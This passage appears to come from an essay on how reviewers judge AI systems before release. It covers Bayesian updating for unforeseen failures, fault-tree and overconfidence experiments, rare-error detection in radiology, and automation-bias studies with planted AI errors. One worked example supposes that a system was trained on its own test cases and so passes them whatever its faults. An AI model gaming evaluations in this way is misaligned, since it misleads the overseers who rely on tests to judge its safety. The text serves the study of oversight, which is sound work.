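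Someone may eventually think of one of the missing possibilities, and everyone then has to adjust their probabilities to include it. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule for this, because it only redistributes probability among the hypotheses it started with.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer the best-known rule. They are economists, and they derive it from assumptions about how people choose, including that a person's ranking of lotteries does not depend on which other acts are available. Reverse Bayesianism says that a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that a person had already considered, and P and P⁺ are her probabilities before and after she becomes aware of the new one, then

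P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose a reviewer had left "something else" off her list. After the clean test she would put 99.1% on safe and 0.9% on the known failure, odds of about 107 to 1. A colleague then mentions recorded conversations, and she gives this new failure 5%. She scales the other two down to 94.1% and 0.88%, so the odds between them stay the same. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep those odds, but it doesn't determine whether the new failure should get 5% or 50%.

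Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the same ratios but take the new hypothesis out of a catch-all. They call their approach open-minded Bayesianism and illustrate it with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and uses a strip to test each for Salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes carry the bacteria if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and 20% if it doesn't. All five strips are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. If she first thought a careful and a careless kitchen equally likely, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

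But the result was very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the strips themselves were contaminated. Contaminated strips would give five positives every time. She gives this hypothesis the prior it would have had at the start, taken from the catch-all, and works out how likely the result would be if it were true. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. The odds between a careless and a careful kitchen do not change, and she does not put a number on what is left in the catch-all.

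The inspector looked for another explanation because her result was so improbable. When a system passes its tests, the result doesn't prompt reviewers to do the same, because it isn't surprising. In the worked example, a pass was about 85% likely beforehand, and it was certain if the system was safe, which was the leading hypothesis.

Giving a new hypothesis full credit for old evidence is also risky, since people can keep inventing hypotheses that fit whatever has already happened. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the method therefore loses standard Bayesianism's guarantee that a person's predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis if it is among those she considers. The paper fixes this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting data collected before it was proposed. Under this rule, the inspector would have to open a fresh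 packet of strips and test again, which seems sensible whichever theory is right.

### When a new possibility changes the old odds

A new possibility can also change how evidence bears on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a man whose partner said she would be working late. He sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning him a surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship. Under reverse Bayesianism, he should keep the old ratio between those two probabilities, but he is surely reasonable to change it.

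Something similar can happen in the worked example. After the system passes, the reviewers realise that it may have been trained on their test cases, in which case it would pass them whatever its faults. They put the chance of this at 20%, whether or not the system is safe. A system with the known failure would then pass 24% of the time instead of 5%, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The odds of safe against known failure fall from 107 to 1 to about 22 to 1, and the probability of the known failure goes back up from 0.9% to about 4%. These estimates change even though the reviewers have only thought of the possibility and haven't learned whether it is true.

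A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this into two steps. The reviewers first become aware of the new possibility and keep their old odds, then draw a conclusion from it and change them. Steele and Stefánsson call this division artificial because nothing happens between the steps to justify the second. They accept that the rule may hold in the narrower settings for which others designed it, such as the competing scientific hypotheses of Wenmackers and Romeijn. Outside those settings, they think it holds only when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. On either view, whenever someone suggests a new possibility, a reviewer in practice has to ask whether it undermines evidence she has already counted.

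### What to do before anyone has thought of it

Reverse Bayesianism in its original form applies only once a new possibility has arisen, so it can't guide reviewers during the review. The other approaches can, but they differ on whether to assign a probability to "something else."

Wenmackers and Romeijn say it should not. Between discoveries, their reasoner makes only conditional statements, so the reviewers would report that the system is 99.1% likely to be safe, supposing that it either is safe or has the known failure. This is honest, and the figure doesn't depend on the arbitrary 0.05 and 0.9. But someone has to decide whether to release the system, and that decision depends partly on how likely the supposition is to be true. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge the complaint that a person must commit herself at some point, but accept this drawback in return for leaving room for new theories.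 By contrast, de Canson would let the reviewers use a number if they have evidence for one, and observes that it can be just as hard to choose between two familiar hypotheses.

Steele and Stefánsson object to a catch-all that is supposed to cover every other way the world might be, because they doubt that anyone can grasp such a totality. They also don't want to build a catch-all into a general model of reasoning, since some people don't realize that their awareness is limited. They allow a more modest version for people who suspect they have left something out, which stands for whatever those people think they may have missed. Experience can inform its size.

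One example is the release of a moth in Australia in the 1920s to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A conservationist of the time might have asked whether the moth would eat the cactus but not whether it would become a pest itself. The moth destroyed the cactus, but other imported species caused serious trouble. Someone who knows that history may be unable to say what will go wrong when she releases a new species, but she has good reason to expect a problem she hasn't listed.

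Such expectations are subject to rules. In a talk abstract from Stockholm University, Stefánsson says that people are almost completely free in how they respond once their awareness has grown, but that there are strict limits on how they may expect to respond before it grows. His book with Steele defends a principle called Awareness Reflection. Reflection principles link a person's present confidence to the confidence she expects to have later. If the reviewers expect a year of surprises to lower their confidence in the system's safety to 80% on average, they should not report 94% today.

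A track record would therefore change the worked example a good deal. Suppose that four of the last ten comparable systems had a serious failure that nobody had listed before testing. The reviewers might then start "something else" at 0.40 instead of 0.05 and shrink the other two priors in proportion. After the same clean test, the probability that the system is safe would be about 58%, and the probability of "something else" would be about 41%. The odds that the system is safe rather than has the known failure would still be 107 to 1.

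## Experiments on how experts imagine failures

In the worked example, the reviewers gave "something else" a starting probability of 5%, with little basis. Psychologists have tested how well people make this kind of estimate, including people who work in the field concerned. Several experiments use a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, usually with one branch for all other causes. The experimenters remove some of the branches and see whether people raise their estimate for "other" to cover the missing causes.

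### The car that would not start

In the original experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students had to think of 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimate how many of those delays each branch caused. The instructions said that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same three psychologists, reprints the instructions and the main results.

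Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 26 saw one without the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Leaving a cause off the tree doesn't make it less likely, so the missing causes belonged under "other". Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of delays to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. The 29 students who never saw those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other", but they put 14.0% there.

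Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree, and 16 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" due on the shortened tree | "Other" given | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
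|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column divides the actual rise in "other" by the rise that should have occurred. For the first group of students, "other" rose by 6.2 points when it should have risen by 39.0.

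On average, the 29 students answered almost exactly as if the three missing branches did not exist. Someone who completely forgot those branches would take the full-tree figures for the battery, fuel, the engine and "other" and scale them up to 100%. That gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for "other". The students gave 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%.

The mechanics did better than that, putting 21.5% under "other" when the same scaling would have left them with 9.7%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other" and students with the same tree moved 16%. But the groups were small, and the chapter lists only their averages. If individual answers for "other" had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an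 assumed figure), chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the mechanics' 21.5% and the students' 14.0% about one time in ten. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the mechanics' own shortfall of more than 22 points. The missing causes were not obscure, since mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the ignition system for about a quarter of all failures.

A second study found the same result, and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. The second finding matters more for reviews, because it suggests that an incomplete list of failure modes can make the whole system look safer, as well as skew attention towards the items on the list.

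Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how much detail appeared under each branch of the tree and whether a branch was divided. The amount of detail made little difference, and naming a branch was enough for people to judge how much trouble it would cause. When the same set of problems appeared as two branches instead of one, people blamed it for about 30% more failures. A review form with one line for medication errors and two for omissions might similarly lead readers to attribute more failures to omissions, regardless of how often each type of error occurs.

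### Why the missing causes do not reach "other"

Perhaps the students didn't think of a faulty starter motor because nothing on the page reminded them of it. Or they may have thought of it but counted it under "battery", since a car that only clicks when the driver turns the key could have either problem. They may also have assumed that the diagram included the main causes, as such lists normally do, and reasonably concluded that anything missing was minor. If so, the experiment shows only that people trust the information a psychologist gives them.

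Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how believable the cover story was, separately observed which causes people came up with, and checked how people sorted causes into categories. Failure to think of causes was a broad threat to this sort of estimate. Unclear categories added to the problem wherever the designer of a tree could not remove them. Trust in the diagram explained none of the shortfall, although people had clear expectations about what a believable fault tree looks like.

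That last result weakens a natural defence of reviewers who give little weight to risks missing from a vendor's list. A physician might say she assumed the vendor had listed the main dangers. She may believe that, but people in the experiment underestimated "other" for a different reason, so warning reviewers that the list is unreliable might not correct the error. The car study's instructions already included a mild warning of that kind.

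Knowing more about a subject reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the first experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but still did not fully allow for the missing branches. This result fits the gap between the mechanics and the students, which makes that gap less likely to be due to chance.

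In the second experiment, some people had to think of a few reasons for the failure and others had to think of more. Those who had to produce more reasons gave "other" a lower share, although a longer list should have raised it if examples alone drove the estimates. They found the task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there was not much left to find. Methods that have reviewers list further causes themselves could have the same effect.

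Two further experiments suggest that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject. These people judged by how easily they could recall causes, while people with more knowledge judged by the causes they recalled. An expert who remembers five more ways for a car to fail will take them into account, even if they were hard to recall. But this advantage doesn't extend to failures that have not happened yet, because nobody can remember them.

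### Causes the experimenters already knew

Fischhoff and colleagues could work out what belonged under "other" only because they had drawn the missing branches themselves. The mechanics knew those branches too. A mechanic with 15 years' experience has repaired many starter motors and would have needed only a brief reminder to think of them. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, the experiment is about possibilities that people overlook and has no direct bearing on possibilities that nobody could yet have conceived of.

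The branch for other problems on the full tree has the same limitation. Mechanics put 6.0% there, and the experiment cannot show whether that was too much or too little. The 44.1% also came from the estimates of 13 other mechanics, not from repair records. Strictly, the experiment tests whether people give consistent answers to two drawings of the same problem, which can show that some answers are wrong but cannot confirm that any are right.

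It is even harder to test experts' estimates against failures that have not happened yet. A flat battery in an electronic key or a software fault can now leave a driver stranded. Nobody in 1978 could have checked an estimate of "other" against causes like these.

These experiments show that people allow for far too little of what is missing from a list of causes, even when they know the missing causes well and have read that the list is incomplete. That is already a problem for a review. It is plausible that people do even worse with unknown causes than with forgotten ones, because no reminder could bring the unknown ones to mind, but the experiments do not establish this. Cars were familiar, and a mechanic may have felt no need to allow for many surprises, while a physician looking at her first AI system might allow for more simply because it is new to her. The mechanics were also filling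 in a questionnaire, whereas a team of reviewers can consult records and talk to one another for weeks.

### What experience brings to mind

Psychologists use the term availability for the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it can lead people to overestimate how common an event is when a recent disaster or a frightening film has made it easy to recall.

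Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues studied the habit in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 41 causes of death. In one version, they told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from each of the other 40 causes. Participants had a fair idea of which causes were common or rare, but overestimated deaths from the rare ones and underestimated deaths from the common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which killed about 11 times as many.

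Newspapers may be part of the explanation. Slovic and colleagues describe a follow-up in which researchers examined alternate months of a year's coverage in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. People's estimates had a correlation of about 0.7 with the coverage, and the correlation was stronger when the researchers held the true death rates constant. This doesn't prove that newspapers cause the errors, since editors may also print what readers already worry about.

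Experts know more cases than newspaper readers do, but they too know only a selection. The bad discharge summaries a physician remembers contain mistakes that doctors made and somebody later noticed. Wrong doses are prominent among these mistakes, so it is not surprising that dosing errors topped the list in the invented hospital. Doctors rarely make up a reason for a change they ordered themselves, so their colleagues have few memories of made-up reasons.

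Availability can also make people too worried. Slovic and colleagues point out that just discussing a remote danger makes it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA suggested that newly created organisms might escape and cause contamination, and quickly regretted it when people in the public debate began to treat the hypothetical danger as real. Reviewers who invent ways for a system to fail may likewise overrate those failures while still underrating the ones they did not think of.

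#### Anchoring on the worst known case

An estimate can also stay too close to the number a person starts from, which psychologists call anchoring. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that 50,000 Americans died each year in motor vehicle accidents, and a second group that 1,000 died each year from electrocution. Both figures were accurate, but people who started from the smaller one gave lower estimates for most other causes of death. For some causes, the two groups' estimates differed by up to a factor of five.

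Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 about people living on flood plains. The floods these people had recently been through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought they needed to worry about. Kates blamed much of the difficulty of improving flood control on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Slovic and colleagues treat this as an example of availability. It looks just as much like anchoring, with a remembered flood as the starting point, and field observations cannot easily separate the two. Either way, a longer record would sooner or later contain a larger flood than any recorded so far.

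Protective measures can make past losses a worse guide to future losses. Slovic and colleagues report that dams and levees made floods rarer but gave people a false sense of security, which led them to build more on the flood plain. Each flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Someone who forecast losses only from old floods would have missed this, because the new houses were not there during those floods. An AI system that is nearly always right could have a similar effect in a hospital if doctors gradually stop opening the patient's record.

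#### Familiar solutions in unfamiliar cases

*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) surveys what psychology can teach engineers who assess safety. Experts know many rules for the problems they usually meet, and they see a new problem more abstractly than a lay person would, which helps them find the right rule. They therefore have to reason from scratch less often, but when they do, they seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. An expert's typical error is to apply a well-learned rule to a situation it doesn't fit.

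A physician who has read thousands of letters from other doctors has probably learned that a clear, well-organised letter comes from someone who knew the patient and looked at the chart. This rule is useful for doctors' letters and saves her from checking every line. But a language model writes clearly and in good order whether or not it has the facts right. She can stop relying on the rule if someone explains this to her, but she may not notice on her own that she is using it.

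Strigini works on the dependability of computers, not in psychology, and his survey draws on textbooks and reviews. He warns that his choice of sources favours a pessimistic view of human judgement, that scholars disagree about how good people are at intuitive statistics, and that results from small experiments may not apply to a particular expert. He therefore concludes only that people should not trust an expert's intuitive statistical judgement without first looking at the expert and the problem.

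#### Knowledge that rests on unnoticed assumptions

People can also feel that they understand something without having examined an assumption their understanding depends on. When Fischhoff and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, 30% gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide. Suicide is more common in the death statistics that Slovic and colleagues print, with about 24,600 suicides to 18,900 homicides. These people may have found murders easier to recall and taken this as knowledge of how often murders happen. Slovic and colleagues think that being unaware of such assumptions is a large part of why people are so sure of wrong answers.

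Engineers can make a similar mistake about a machine they designed. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, which failed on several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Knowing the parts was not enough to predict how the whole aircraft would behave. A single case, picked because it went wrong, cannot show how often designers misjudge their own work, but it does show that such a gap in understanding can persist in a design team made up entirely of experts.

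### Why confidence stays high

People can leave things out without feeling unsure, so a hospital can't rely on their doubt to tell when to be careful. Calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, is poor when people feel most certain. In the experiment on causes of death, 66 participants chose the more common cause in each pair and stated the odds that they were right.

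| Stated odds of being right | Correct answers if well calibrated | Correct answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 66% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | nearly 100% | 90% |

People who felt slightly unsure judged their own accuracy fairly well. But as the odds people gave of being right rose from 3 to 1 to 100 to 1, their accuracy hardly improved. When they put the chance of a mistake at one in a million, they were wrong one time in ten.

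Instruction helped a little. Before a second experiment, participants heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, learned what calibration means, and were urged to aim for it. They still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions, and only 83% of those answers were right.

In other studies, participants could bet money on their odds. For every answer to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, they would pay a dollar if it was wrong. In return, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones, and pay them a dollar if it was red. Someone whose odds were accurate would come out ahead. But only 83% of these answers were right, so a player who gave 100 of them would expect to pay $17 and collect about $2. Most participants were eager to play, so they evidently believed the odds they had stated. They lost a good deal of money,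 which the experimenters gave back.

These were lay people, mostly answering questions outside their own field, but experts have not always done better within theirs. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range around the prediction that was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

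If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of seven misses would have been one in 128. But they all judged the same embankment, and unusual clay would have caused errors in all their estimates, so the result is closer to one surprising outcome than to seven. It still gives reason to doubt that agreement among several eminent experts makes a forecast safe.

Slovic and colleagues report that when various groups of people set ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside. They also report that a committee that checked a large American study of nuclear accidents was certain that the study's ranges were too narrow. One explanation is again anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction.

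Everyday experience does little to correct this confidence. Drivers who speed and follow too closely usually arrive safely, and each safe trip seems to confirm their skill. Slovic and colleagues estimated the chance of a fatal accident at about one in 3.5 million on a single trip and about 1% over 50 years of driving, so even many bad drivers could drive for a lifetime without one.

The same is true of engineers when what they build rarely fails. Slovic and colleagues write that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, and that engineers typically do not calculate this probability. An engineer who worked on 20 ordinary dams would have about a 94% chance of never seeing one fail this way. After the Teton Dam in the United States collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the many problems that came up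 during construction.

A physician who signs off AI summaries is in a similar position. If she reads 1,000 a year and a failure occurs once in 10,000, she will see it about once in ten years. If she overlooks it and the patient's family doctor later corrects it without telling her, she will remember that summary as a good one. Her confidence can grow every year even if her ability to catch this failure stays the same.

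### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Expert intuition can still be useful. Strigini describes it as pattern recognition, in which a new problem brings the right solution to mind because the expert has met many like it. He sets three conditions for acquiring it. The expert must have seen a large, fair sample of the relevant kind of problem. She must have learned the right answers, or at least where she went wrong. And the information available to her must bear closely enough on the answer, because she can learn to make only weak predictions from weak evidence.

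One person can meet these conditions for some failures and not for others. A physician has seen thousands of prescriptions, and a pharmacist or a patient soon tells her if a dose looks wrong, so her sense that a dose is odd is probably quite reliable. But she has seen few invented reasons for a change of dose, and hardly anyone would have told her about the ones she missed. She may feel equally sure in both cases, and she signs off on the whole summary.

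The conditions are hardest to meet when an expert judges that nothing is missing. Strigini notes that omissions are difficult to find, and that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees she has seen before. She may notice a gap that people in her field often leave. For a new kind of system, she has no earlier trees to compare it with, and nobody can yet say which existing trees were complete.

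Very strong safety claims have the same problem. Suppose an engineer says that a product will probably fail less than once in a billion hours. Strigini argues that to have learned this from experience, she would need to have seen several similar products convincingly achieve that rate, which by Butler and Finelli's figures would take far longer than a career. He suggests asking whether the expert has usually been right, in enough cases for her record to be meaningful. If that can't be shown, he suggests asking whether she can explain how she used the evidence well enough for someone else to check it.

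He also distinguishes between approving a system and objecting to it. When the required reliability is very high, it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will fall short than one who approves it, because the objector may well have seen projects fail in that way. In the hospital example, the physician who objected to the missing cardiology appointments was relying on the many letters she had read that included them. When she and her four colleagues approved the rest of the summaries, they had no experience of the failures that the hospital's new recording software would cause.

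## Experiments on how experts spot errors put in front of them

A qualified reviewer can miss a failure even when it appears in the sample. To measure how often this happens, researchers add something to the material so they know exactly what the expert should have found. Vision researchers have done this with medical images for years, and more recent experiments have used AI advice.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

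*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 experienced radiologists the familiar task of finding lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in CT scans. Each radiologist read five scans, each with 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla faded in and out near a nodule over five images. The gorilla was 48 times as large as the average nodule, yet 20 of the radiologists did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

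This is an example of inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task miss something obvious that they did not expect. A sharper image would probably not have helped the 12 who looked straight at the gorilla, because they were searching for small bright spots and the gorilla was large and dark.

Expertise can help people notice something unexpected. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that none of the novices in the experiment saw the gorilla. Skilled basketball players are more likely than beginners to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game. But the same paper reports that expertise can also make people more likely to miss what they aren't expecting.

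According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, noticing one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice others. A physician who has just found a wrong dose in an AI summary may likewise read the rest less closely. Telling reviewers which errors to look for should help them find those errors, but it may also draw their attention away from a kind of error that nobody put on the list.

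### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In North America, screening finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a typical laboratory search task, the target is there half the time. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) were the first researchers in visual cognition to ask whether this difference matters, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, misses rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

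Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the session. Both settings used the same images, so the difference cannot be due to harder images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists.

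This is partly because people stop looking sooner when nearly every image is clean. They get used to moving on and inspect less of each image before deciding that nothing is there. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer. Habit can also contribute, because someone who has pressed "nothing there" hundreds of times may press it before she has finished thinking.

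Rarity can also change how much evidence a person wants before she raises an alarm, as a simple model from signal detection theory shows. Suppose a physician forms an impression of how suspicious each AI summary is. Her impressions vary, but on average a summary with an error looks more suspicious than a clean one by two standard deviations. Let p be the share of summaries that contain an error. Counting false alarms and misses equally, she makes the fewest mistakes by flagging a summary only when her impression is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a faulty summary as from a clean one.

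| Share of summaries with an error | Required likelihood ratio | Errors she misses | Clean summaries she flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |

Her ability to tell faulty summaries from clean ones is the same in every row. She misses more errors in the last row because errors there are so rare that a slightly suspicious summary is nearly always fine. In medicine, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, which should lower her threshold for flagging a summary. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, the best policy at an error rate of 1% is to flag 3.6% of clean summaries, and she still misses 42% of the errors.

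Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one attempt helped. It inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

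These experiments used pictures, and checking a letter against a patient's record is a different task. But reviewers who read one clean summary after another may plausibly also read faster and want stronger evidence before flagging an error. If so, each improvement in an AI system makes its remaining errors harder to catch, and an experiment in which errors are common would overstate the share that reviewers catch in ordinary work.

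### Planted errors in AI output

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people from Taiwanese universities, all with a degree and teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could change their own score. Dong and colleagues had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points each. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

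Eight of the altered scores turned out to be unsuitable, for example because the experts disagreed about the right score. For the other 26, raters caught the error 44% of the time. An error counted as caught if the rater gave the score a 1 or a 2 for agreement. Raters also doubted 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Large errors were easier to catch, with a detection rate of 55% for scores four points off and 29% for scores two points off.

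A detection rate of 44% would raise the upper bound based on the hospital's 500 clean summaries from 0.6% to about 1.4%. False alarms may be the bigger problem in practice. In the experiment, about a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong, and roughly six in ten of the raters' objections were justified. If only one output in 100 were wrong and the raters behaved the same way, about 4% of their objections would be justified. For an error that occurs once in 2,000 outputs, they would raise about 450 false alarms for each error they caught. A project team that receives hundreds of mistaken objections will probably stop reading them carefully and overlook failures that reviewers did notice.

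The raters kept most of their own scores, revising 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a problem without acting on it, but this is too harsh on the raters, because someone who has already scored a video has no reason to change that score when the AI's is wrong. Only 17% of the revisions next to planted errors moved towards the planted score, which is about 11 of 312 ratings. A physician who signs off AI summaries, however, has no summary of her own to fall back on, so if she doubts one and doesn't act, the error stays in it.

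The experiment also turned up an error that nobody had planted. A video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation before they saw any AI output, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system correctly flagged the mistake. If each rater had an independent, even chance of noticing it, all 12 would have missed it about one time in 4,000. They much more likely shared a gap in their knowledge, which adding raters with the same background would not have filled.

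### Deferring to the machine

The DNA error got through because the raters did not know enough. Reviewers can also let an error through because they have no time to check, or because they trust the machine over their own judgment. Only the last is automation bias. The three causes call for different remedies. A better-qualified reviewer helps when knowledge is lacking, and a lighter workload helps when time is short, but these remedies may not help a reviewer who could see the right answer and still chose the machine's.

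Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment in which teachers needed almost no subject knowledge to spot a wrong grade. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one of two versions. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the work deserved an 8 and the suggested grade was too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was right, so the work deserved a 2 and the suggested grade was too high. The researchers randomly labelled the suggested grade as coming from a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

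In the harsh version, the teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI system had. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

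The AI label distorted teachers' grades less than the suggested grade itself did. The suggested 5 was three points too low, and even when it was labelled as a colleague's, teachers corrected only a little more than half of that error on average. They did worse with the lenient grade, ending 1.93 points from the fair grade under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label. Some may have wanted to be kind to a weak student. But much of what looks like deference to AI is probably anchoring on any suggested number, which the AI label increases in some cases.

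Goulas and colleagues found the largest effects of the AI label among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but they warn that the evidence for differences between some of these groups is weak. The teachers had little at stake, since they were grading an imaginary student in return for a €0.50 donation to charity.

#### Clinicians with wrong advice

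*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect in radiologists. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
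|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The differences between the two columns are somewhat larger than the harm from wrong advice, because right advice probably also improved the ratings in the first column.

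Errors in AI recommendations can also mislead physicians who have had training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by an average of about 28 points.

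The physicians could also ignore the AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the group average probably includes some physicians who never saw the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a method called Joint Activity Testing, in which people and an AI tool work together on a range of cases, including some where the tool does badly. The method reports results for good and bad AI performance separately instead of averaging them. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated from 1 to 10 how worried they were about each patient. They worked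 without AI, with the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, with vital-sign data highlighted by the AI, or with both the prediction and the highlighting.

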